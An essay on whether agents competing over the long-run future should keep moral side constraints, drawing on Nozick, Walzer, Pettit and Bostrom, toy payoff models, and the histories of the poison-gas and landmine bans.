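Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the best-known defence of refusing to do certain things to people whatever the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates it with a case in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B, who is innocent. Nozick holds that A must not kill B. The rule against killing limits what A may do, and A cannot satisfy it by reducing the number of killings by others.

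This can look paradoxical, because if killing is so bad, it seems that A should want as little of it as possible. Nozick replied that each person has only one life. Someone who has a tooth pulled to avoid worse pain later gets the benefit himself, but if A kills B to save X, Y and Z, nothing makes up for B's loss. A utilitarian can accept that people are separate and still think that three deaths are worse than one. Nozick therefore also needs to show that because B gains nothing, A may not sacrifice him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his case for this step as suggestive but not compelling.

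Another objection concerns the constraint's strength. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), the philosopher Richard Arneson accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Showing that B's rights count for something, even for a great deal, does not show that they outweigh everything else. Nozick left open in a footnote whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

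If large enough stakes can override a constraint, someone has to specify how large. A fixed threshold, such as a million lives, would give hardly any protection in a contest for the whole future, because even a tiny share of that future would be worth more. Walzer's later test is more robust because it depends on whether a community will survive, not on how much it could win.

Some side constraints can also be much more of a disadvantage than others. Nozick's rule forbids unprovoked killing, so someone who follows it can fight an invader. The Moriori elders followed a broader rule that also forbade killing in self-defence. An agent that may defend itself but may not attack, enslave or torture gives up some ways of winning without becoming easy to defeat.

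Nozick also explored a weaker kind of right, which others may override if they fully compensate the person they harm. An agent that gained 100 by causing a harm of 30 could in principle compensate its victims and still gain overall, but not if the harm were 150. But nobody can compensate the dead, and many ruthless strategies depend on killing people or keeping what they produce. Nozick also recognised that even compensated victims would have been used as means.

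### Very large futures and extreme suffering

Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, and some think the future could be so large that almost any present harm is small beside it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that, even on conservative assumptions, every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses a hundred trillion potential human lives. He concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed. But the same reasoning could seem to excuse nearly anything. If the whole future in the model is worth a billion instead of 1,000, an extra tenth of it is worth 100 million. A two-in-a-million chance of winning that tenth is then worth 200, enough to justify a harm of 150 that is sure to happen.

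An atrocity also has a very small chance of backfiring. It might unite rivals against the agent that committed it, or bring the agent's cruellest members to power. If there is also a two-in-a-million chance that this loses the agent a tenth of the future, the expected loss cancels the expected gain and only the certain harm is left. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to know which is larger. The argument for ruthlessness is stronger when there is good evidence that it will work, but contests that last thousands of years provide little such evidence.

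Leading defenders of prioritizing the far future have not endorsed ruthlessness. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that we ought to do what is best for the far future when the stakes are very high, but they limit this argument to cases where doing so violates no serious side constraint. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns that calculations that favour doing harm for a good end are almost never correct in practice.

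Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Karl Popper wrote in 1945 that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another person's pain. An agent that multiplied suffering by ten would count the harm of 30 as 300 and reject the strategy if the only gain were a happier future.

But influence can also prevent suffering. If an extra tenth of the future would let the same agent prevent suffering that it counts as 400, the agent should inflict the 300 to get that tenth. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have a duty to kill everyone painlessly if he could. People with suffering-focused views can avoid that conclusion by adding side constraints or valuing other things too. Without such additions, their views still allow harm that prevents worse harm, even though they rule out harm for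 the sake of pleasure.

### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks power over people can wrong them even if its holder treats them well. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he describes an employer who could fire his workers for speaking out about politics but lets them say what they like at election time. They can speak only because he allows it, so he dominates them. They have more to worry about if he is likely to turn hostile, but they have a complaint even if he almost certainly won't.

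If Pettit is right, a conqueror who governs kindly keeps doing harm after the fighting ends. The harm lasts as long as the ruler has power over the subjects, because their freedom depends on the ruler's goodwill. Whether ruthlessness still beats restraint depends on how much this harm counts. If domination takes away 10% of the future's value, ruthlessness yields 450 and is still better, but if it takes away 30%, ruthlessness yields 350 and is worse. A winner could reduce the harm by giving its subjects rights that it couldn't withdraw, but it would then have less of the influence it fought for.

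Pettit objects to power over people's basic liberties, such as being able to move home, make contracts and associate with others, rather than to every kind of power. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A power to impose trivial penalties may need no legal check, and social disapproval may be enough to restrain some larger powers. Someone with a very minor power over others may therefore not be doing anything seriously wrong.

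Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, objects that if unused power counts as domination, then domination is inescapable, because any group might gang up on someone. Pettit answers that an agent who can interfere with you now differs from one who might come to exist. When you walk into a café full of racists, they already dominate you as a group if each knows that the others would support them in throwing you out, but not if all are willing and none knows this about the others. By the same reasoning, a strong competitor doesn't dominate everyone it might one day defeat.

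Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is being placed below another person in a hierarchy, and that this is less serious when it is brief, limited or easy to escape. Permanent rule over much of the future would be none of these. But he thinks only individuals can be above a person in this way, so his complaint would apply to a dictator but not directly to a victorious state or company.

In his earlier work, Pettit treated freedom from domination as a goal to promote rather than a side constraint. His view could therefore allow some domination in order to end more of it, as when British warships entered Brazilian ports in 1850 to stop the slave trade.

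### Threats against agents that care

Caring about harm gives rivals something to threaten, just as Alice could threaten to mistreat the animals Bob cared about. Suppose the agent that held back now has its 400, and a rival demands resources worth 100, threatening otherwise to cause suffering that the agent would count as a loss of 150. The agent loses less by giving in, so it hands over the resources and is left with 300. The shortfall can therefore be larger than in the basic model, which left out harm that rivals threaten in order to get something.

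The agent invites threats mainly by being likely to pay. Suppose the rival loses 20 by carrying out a threat and gains 100 from a payment. Threatening is profitable on average only if the agent pays more than one time in six. An agent can care deeply about hostages and still have a firm policy of never paying, as the British and American governments say they do with kidnappers. The policy is painful to keep, because each refusal leaves a hostage in danger. It also fails against a rival who doesn't believe it, or who wants to hurt the hostages anyway.

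A side constraint helps against one type of threat. Suppose W says that he will kill X, Y and Z unless A kills B. If A only wants as few killings as possible, A will obey, and W can use A to kill people for him. If W knows that A would never kill an innocent person, he has nothing to gain by making this threat. But he can still demand money, since paying him would not break A's rule.

The agent could try to stop caring about the hostages, which would remove the reason to threaten them. But it would then have no objection to hurting them itself. That is a very large sacrifice for a better bargaining position, and a reputation for refusing demands provides much of the same protection.

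### Losing to somebody worse

So far, whatever rivals control has been worth nothing to the agent. Suppose instead that the rival is a tyrant whose rule over the whole future would be worth −1,000. Giving up a tenth of the future then loses the agent 100 and does another 100 worth of damage, so ruthlessness that prevents this is better by 50 even when the harm is 150. If the rival is fairly decent and its rule over the whole future would be worth 800, giving up a tenth loses only 20 overall, so even a harm of 30 is too much.

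An agent that refuses to be ruthless may therefore let down people who depend on it to win. Walzer considers it a criticism to say that his candidate wants to win without getting his hands dirty, because by running the candidate made a commitment to everyone who thinks the election matters.

But rivals usually believe this about each other. If North and South both use captives because each thinks the other would govern terribly, neither gains ground and the captives suffer for nothing. One side's restraint can sometimes prevent this by encouraging the other to hold back too. Carlsmith compares restraint toward a rival that likes the contest for its own sake to cooperating with a program that always defects.

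Britain's war against Nazi Germany is a good test, because there is little doubt about which side was worse. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that the likelihood of a Nazi victory justified bombing German cities until about the end of 1941, even though the bombing was gravely wrong. He thought later raids were wrong and had no such justification. But even when defeat would be a catastrophe, a cruel method is justified only if it makes defeat less likely, and it is doubtful that the early bombing helped much. The Butt report of August 1941, which used photographs taken during raids, found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them.

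### Ruthless now, good later

The heaviest bombing of German cities came in the last year of the war, long after the danger of a German victory had passed. By then Britain had built a large bomber force and adopted a policy of attacking whole cities. An agent that plans to be ruthless only until it is safe may likewise continue after the danger has passed.

In the model, the plan works if the agent does a harm of 30, wins half the future and then acts on its original values. If it never acts on them, and its half of the future is then worth nothing, restraint is better when the chance of this is more than 14%, since 500 × 0.86 − 30 = 400. If the contest has several rounds, each with a 3% chance that the agent loses its original values, five rounds push the total chance above 14%. If the agent's corrupted successors would do active harm, restraint is better at an even lower chance.

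The plan can also fail without value drift, if the agent loses its freedom to act on values it still holds. Walzer's candidate worries that making corrupt deals now may prevent him from later achieving what makes the campaign worthwhile. The party boss will expect contracts for the next four years and could expose the candidate if he backs out, whereas an honest opponent would have fewer votes but no obligation to the boss.

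Institutions built to coerce people can long outlast their purpose. Russian serfdom began as a way of supporting soldiers. In 1762 Peter III freed the nobility from compulsory state service, but the peasants remained serfs for another 99 years. Landowners' incomes depended on serfdom, and the tsar depended on landowners to govern the countryside and command the army.

An agent may also keep putting off the time to stop. After one victory there may be another rival, and the argument for being ruthless once more will look as good as it did before. If the agent has to do 30 worth of harm four times to keep the same extra tenth of the future, it has done 120 worth of harm for a gain of 100, even if each decision seemed reasonable when it was made.

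The people who make these decisions also tend to benefit from them. Walzer observes that a politician cannot serve the public without serving himself, since success brings him power and glory. His candidate wonders whether he is tempted to make the deal for the sake of the campaign or his own career. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was making money to give it away. In 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding his customers. It isn't clear how far he believed that good causes justified the risks he took with customers' money, but FTX's collapse also ended the donations he had promised.

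Even honest mistakes lead to too much ruthlessness when many agents face the same choice. Suppose ten agents could each use a method that does 30 units of harm for an actual gain of only 20. Each has an independent 10% chance of overestimating the gain enough to go ahead. There is then a 65% chance that at least one will, and any agent that does will be among those that overestimated the gain most.

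One remedy is to treat moral rules as more binding than case-by-case calculation would suggest. Some utilitarians defend ordinary guilt on these grounds, because a person who feels guilty about breaking a rule will break it only when disaster is close and almost certain. Walzer doubts that this is stable, since someone who believes that guilt is merely useful, and that they have done nothing wrong, will probably stop feeling it. His doubt applies less to institutions. A law against torture can restrain an official who feels no guilt, provided somebody enforces it.

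Another idea is to wait and judge leaders by the results. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty suggested that a leader who does terrible things for a good cause is a criminal if the cause fails and justified if it succeeds. Walzer replied that "history has no powers of absolution", and that good outcomes usually have many causes, some of them accidental. This approach would also reward luck. If ten leaders each commit an atrocity that has a one-in-ten chance of bringing about a golden age, one of them will probably look like a visionary, though he took the same gamble as the rest.

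The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a leader who says a harmful act was necessary has a duty to change the circumstances that made it so, and that the excuse is unconvincing if the leader doesn't try. For instance, a ruler who cannot yet end an unjust war can remove belligerent officials and rethink the alliances that led to it. The same goes for an egg farmer who says competition forces him to use cages. If he campaigns against a ban that would bind all his competitors, including foreign ones, competition was probably not his only reason.

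## Taking ruthless strategies out of the contest

An egg farmer who dislikes cages must either use them or lose money, but a law that bans cages for all farmers spares him that choice. Rivals in other contests could also agree to forbid forced labour, torture or poison gas, so that nobody has to copy these methods or lose to someone who uses them. Somebody has to enforce the agreement, and the competitors most likely to break it are those who never minded the harm.

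### When a ban holds

Bans are easiest to keep when the strategy also hurts whoever uses it. Suppose, in the North and South example, that each army gets 1 less when it keeps captives. North then gets 5 if neither side takes captives and 4 if both do. If North breaks a ban alone, it gets 7 until South notices and takes captives too, and 4 from then on. If South notices after one round, North gains 2 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so breaking the ban leaves North worse off if more than two later rounds remain.

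Without that loss, the threat of retaliation is useless. North gets 8 by cheating and then falls back to 5, which is what it had under the ban, so it loses nothing by trying. The threat is also weak if South minds the harm too much to take captives of its own, because North won't believe South would retaliate.

South then needs some other punishment, such as an embargo, and probably allies. As Christiano noted, a majority can often stop a harmful minority instead of copying it. Suppose ten equal states agree to a ban and one of them gains 3 by breaking it. Each of the other nine can make the cheat lose 0.6, but loses 0.2 itself by doing so. Six of them are enough to make cheating unprofitable if they always catch it, but even all nine are not enough if they catch it only half the time. Each would also prefer to leave the punishing to the others, so one state may end up doing most of it, as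 Britain did when it hunted slave ships for decades largely at its own expense.

### Poison gas

At The Hague in 1899, the European powers agreed not to use shells designed only to spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres. Britain retaliated with chlorine that September, and both sides soon used gas routinely. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers, about 1% of the war's military dead, but didn't win the war for either side.

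The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its manufacture, and many states joined on condition that they could retaliate. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas but did not use them in battle against each other. Churchill asked in July 1944 for a study of gas attacks on German cities. His military advisers recommended against them, partly because Germany would retaliate. Fear of retaliation did not protect people who had no gas of their own. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, Japan used gas in China, and Germany used it to murder Jews and other prisoners in its camps.

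The military historian Bret Devereaux, in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), argues that strong armies gave up gas mainly because it was little use to them. Masks and suits protect trained troops, the wind is unreliable, and explosives do more damage to an enemy that moves quickly. If so, the ban held because armies lost very little by obeying it. It probably also prevented less suffering than it seems to have, since armies used explosives instead.

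The political scientist Richard Price disagreed in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), arguing that low usefulness can't fully explain why armies held back, because the stigma attached to the weapon shaped their view of it. An army that regards gas as shameful trains less with it and finds fewer uses for it. Gas could be effective against people without good protection. Iraq used it against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and in March 1988 killed thousands of people with it in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Other governments did little to punish Iraq at the time.

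The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, depends less on retaliation. It bans possession, sends inspectors into chemical plants and has 193 members, including Russia, China and the United States. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus, but its forces went on to use chemical weapons again. Restraint has held well between states that could retaliate, but much less well where the victims were weak. Both Devereaux and Price can explain this pattern, so a better test is a weapon that armies renounced while some still thought it useful.

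### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines come closer to this, because they can slow an invading army but go on killing civilians for decades after a war. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans making, using, storing and transferring them. Membership later reached 166, but Russia, China and the United States never joined.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland called for their countries to leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said in a joint statement that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that they had to consider every measure that would strengthen their defences (Baltic Sentinel, *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*). Finland gave formal notice of withdrawal on 10 July, citing its defence needs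 in a "deteriorated security environment" (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). Reuters reports that all five countries cited the increased danger from Russia (*Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*, 2025).

The three Baltic states completed their withdrawals from the Ottawa Treaty in December 2025, and Finland followed in January 2026. Poland's took effect on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines again, as Abramson reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

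The convention had bound Russia's neighbours but not Russia, which used mines heavily in Ukraine. No coalition could force Russia to stop, so the neighbours had to choose between copying it and doing without mines. A law that banned farmers from using cages but allowed imports of cage eggs would have the same defect. Finland's government says it still supports the convention's humanitarian goals, so it still seems to care about the harm, but it decided that the harm was worth accepting given the danger.

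The convention's rules also gave threatened states a reason to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months, and Abramson explains that a country at war cannot withdraw. Ukraine tried to "suspend" the treaty in July 2025 instead, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. A state that expects an invasion therefore has to leave while it is still at peace, even if it might never need the mines.

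Not everyone accepts that mines are useful enough to justify this. At the members' meeting in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the departing states' fears, while others said that no military benefit could compare with the human harm. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals can't explain that figure, because none took effect before December, but any new minefields in these countries could add to casualties in later years.

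The two bans differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. More states joined the chemical weapons treaty, and it has inspectors. Still, the comparison partly supports Devereaux's argument, because governments condemned both weapons as inhumane, but several left the treaty banning the one they expected to need.

### Bostrom's single power

These states left the mine treaty because a powerful rival stayed outside it. Bostrom thinks the same problem would defeat any local attempt to protect good lives from long-run competition. His remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

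Bostrom considers two ways to stop his uploads from losing everything that makes life worthwhile. One is to prevent ruthlessly efficient minds from appearing. Careful copying could stop random errors, but minds also change as they learn, grow and combine with each other, so preventing every dangerous change might require a society that never changed. Some people alive now would also happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and he sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

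His other option is to change what competition rewards. A government could ban the outsourcing of mental skills, but that would forgo a lot of useful work, so he prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that live fuller lives. Suppose minds that outsource everything increase their wealth by 10% a year, while minds that keep their friendships and hobbies manage 6%. If the two groups start with equal wealth, transferring 2 percentage points of growth from the first to the second lets both grow at 8%, and neither displaces the other.

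But a neighbouring country that consists only of outsourcers and has no such tax still grows at 10%. After 50 years it will be two and a half times as large as the country with the tax, which started at the same size. The contest is now between countries rather than minds, and the country that protects its citizens' friendships is losing. Its leaders may drop the policy long before the 50 years are up, because they can see that their country will fall behind. Only a power with no outside competitors avoids this problem, which is why Bostrom thinks a singleton is necessary.

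Bostrom gives three reasons why people's own money might not be enough to protect what they love. Efficient minds could rob less efficient ones, either openly or by influencing the law. Values could drift. And if a million people all want good lives to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for it.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a lasting alliance of great powers and even a shared moral code, provided the code includes some means of enforcing itself. A singleton could leave most of life alone and step in only when something threatened its basic laws. It could govern distant stars by building a desire to obey those laws into every settler it sent out, and delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably. It would still be exposed to rivals from elsewhere. Carlsmith, asked about aliens who had never restrained their own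 competition, conceded that a gentler civilisation would probably lose to them or get caught in wasteful arms races. He guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi thinks any one of three conditions might be enough to stop competition from leading to a world that almost nobody would have chosen: a single power, strong cooperation between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If none of these appears, it is hard to see what else would prevent that outcome.

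Multiplying the chances that each condition fails gives a simple estimate of the danger. Suppose someone puts the chance of no world government at 60%, the chance of no strong cooperation without one at 70%, and the chance of no lasting defensive advantage without either at 60%. The product is about 25%. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi doesn't offer such numbers. To get the product below 1%, a person would have to be roughly 80% confident that each condition would hold, even after assuming that the earlier ones had failed, and few people have good grounds for that much confidence.

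History gives mixed evidence on whether a world government will form. Human societies have grown from bands to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled everyone. States might gradually hand over power, though present institutions mostly rely on weak incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with nuclear power from a country that seeks the bomb, but it can't use force. Alternatively, one country might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar leap might take a country from 15% to 95%. The same growth relative to the rest of the world would give it about 75%, which might still be enough. Even a million years of world government would be only a small part of the time that life on Earth has left.

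Cooperation without a ruler can work well on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited their licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that their nets didn't interfere with each other. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Governments have cooperated in a similar way on a global scale to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

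Larger and more hostile groups find it harder to trust each other's promises. One proposal is for states to deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty. Another is for rivals to jointly build machines that enforce their agreements. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows a risk with such machines. Entrants had to write software that appeared to check nuclear warheads properly but was secretly rigged. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling fakes.

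This kind of cooperation also requires everyone to want the result, as the fishers all wanted fish. Carlsmith is optimistic about agreements to end contests that every party dislikes, but locusts would have no reason to join one.

A strong defensive advantage removes the need for agreement. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, foragers there could keep their way of life without competing with farmers. Isolation also protected the Moriori and their law against killing until a British ship brought invaders, which shows how quickly new technology can end a defensive advantage. Such an advantage can also protect a ruler who tortures his subjects.

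### Who restrains the enforcer?

An enforcer strong enough to defeat every ruthless rival could also defeat everyone else. It may dominate people, in Pettit's sense, even if it never mistreats them. People would be safer if they could resist the enforcer, but a group with that power could also protect a forbidden strategy, and no design completely removes this conflict.

A balanced alliance reduces the risk that whoever enforces a ban on ruthless strategies will dominate everyone else. If ten equal states enforce the ban together, nine can stop any one of them, so no single state can rule the rest. The arrangement fails if six of them decide to exploit the other four, or if one grows as strong as the other nine combined.

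A bad world government could also be unusually hard to remove. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state would have no free countries beside it to show people a better life. It could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even keep it safe, since officials can more easily ban all change than work out which changes threaten them. Bostrom ends his paper by warning that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

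Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose a good enforcer would lead to a future worth 80 and a tyrannical one to a future worth −50.

| Value of the future under open competition | Highest chance of tyranny at which the enforcer is still better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 30 | 38% |
| 60 | 15% |

The values are invented, and nobody has good estimates of them or of the chances. The table also leaves out the option of waiting, which favours competition as long as people can still change their minds.

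Carlsmith takes both dangers seriously. He compares an enforcer that stops rivals from growing up to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Limits on reproduction, technology, armies or the settlement of space would need a great deal of foresight and control, and people who ask for such limits tend to imagine their favourite version of them. They might instead get stagnation, or a guild-like power that keeps newcomers out for its own benefit. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against expansion-only values. He adds that people may want similar controls on sadists or on technologies that could destroy everything.

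Hanson rejects the reason for having an enforcer. He thinks people have always justified control over competition by appealing to precious shared values. But if those values are drifting, he argues, a world government would only protect whatever its founders happened to believe. He also suspects that such a government would decay, as old firms, legal systems and software do, because it would have no competitor to expose its failures.

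Hanson's objection has some historical support. If the European powers had founded a world government in 1700, it would probably have protected the slave trade. But competition for profit had built that trade, so leaving everything to competition is no safeguard either. The objection is stronger against an enforcer that tries to preserve a whole way of life than against one that forbids a few methods, such as forced labour, and lets people's other values change.

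### Banning only a few strategies

An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of competitors had to be stopped, but said someone would first have to go through all the other ways good values might lose. Bostrom similarly proposes restraining only agents that reduce the total resources available for good lives. Robots that feel nothing and own property could even be welcome if they made everyone else richer.

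Many countries already let firms compete on price and quality while forbidding fraud, slavery and violence. Another questioner said Carlsmith's conclusion sounded much like liberal democracy's approach to capitalism, and he replied that he wasn't departing far from it. A short list of bans takes less power to enforce and is easier for rivals with different values to accept.

Banning methods also leaves competitors looking for the cruellest one that is still legal. When the EU banned battery cages, many farmers bought slightly larger cages. But it is harder to write a clear law against values than against a method such as burning a galaxy for speed, because real agents are unlikely to be pure locusts. As another member of the audience observed, the first ones would be half-locusts, and lawmakers would have to decide how much love of growth is too much.

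Even a short list of banned strategies can require intrusive enforcement if one violation would be enough to win. If 200 states or companies each have a 1% chance per decade of secretly breaking a ban, the chance that at least one does so in a given decade is 87%. The world has lived with occasional breaches of the chemical weapons ban because gas didn't let anyone conquer their neighbours. If a banned strategy would let its first user overpower everyone else, the enforcer would have to catch nearly every attempt in advance, which means watching everyone who could make one.
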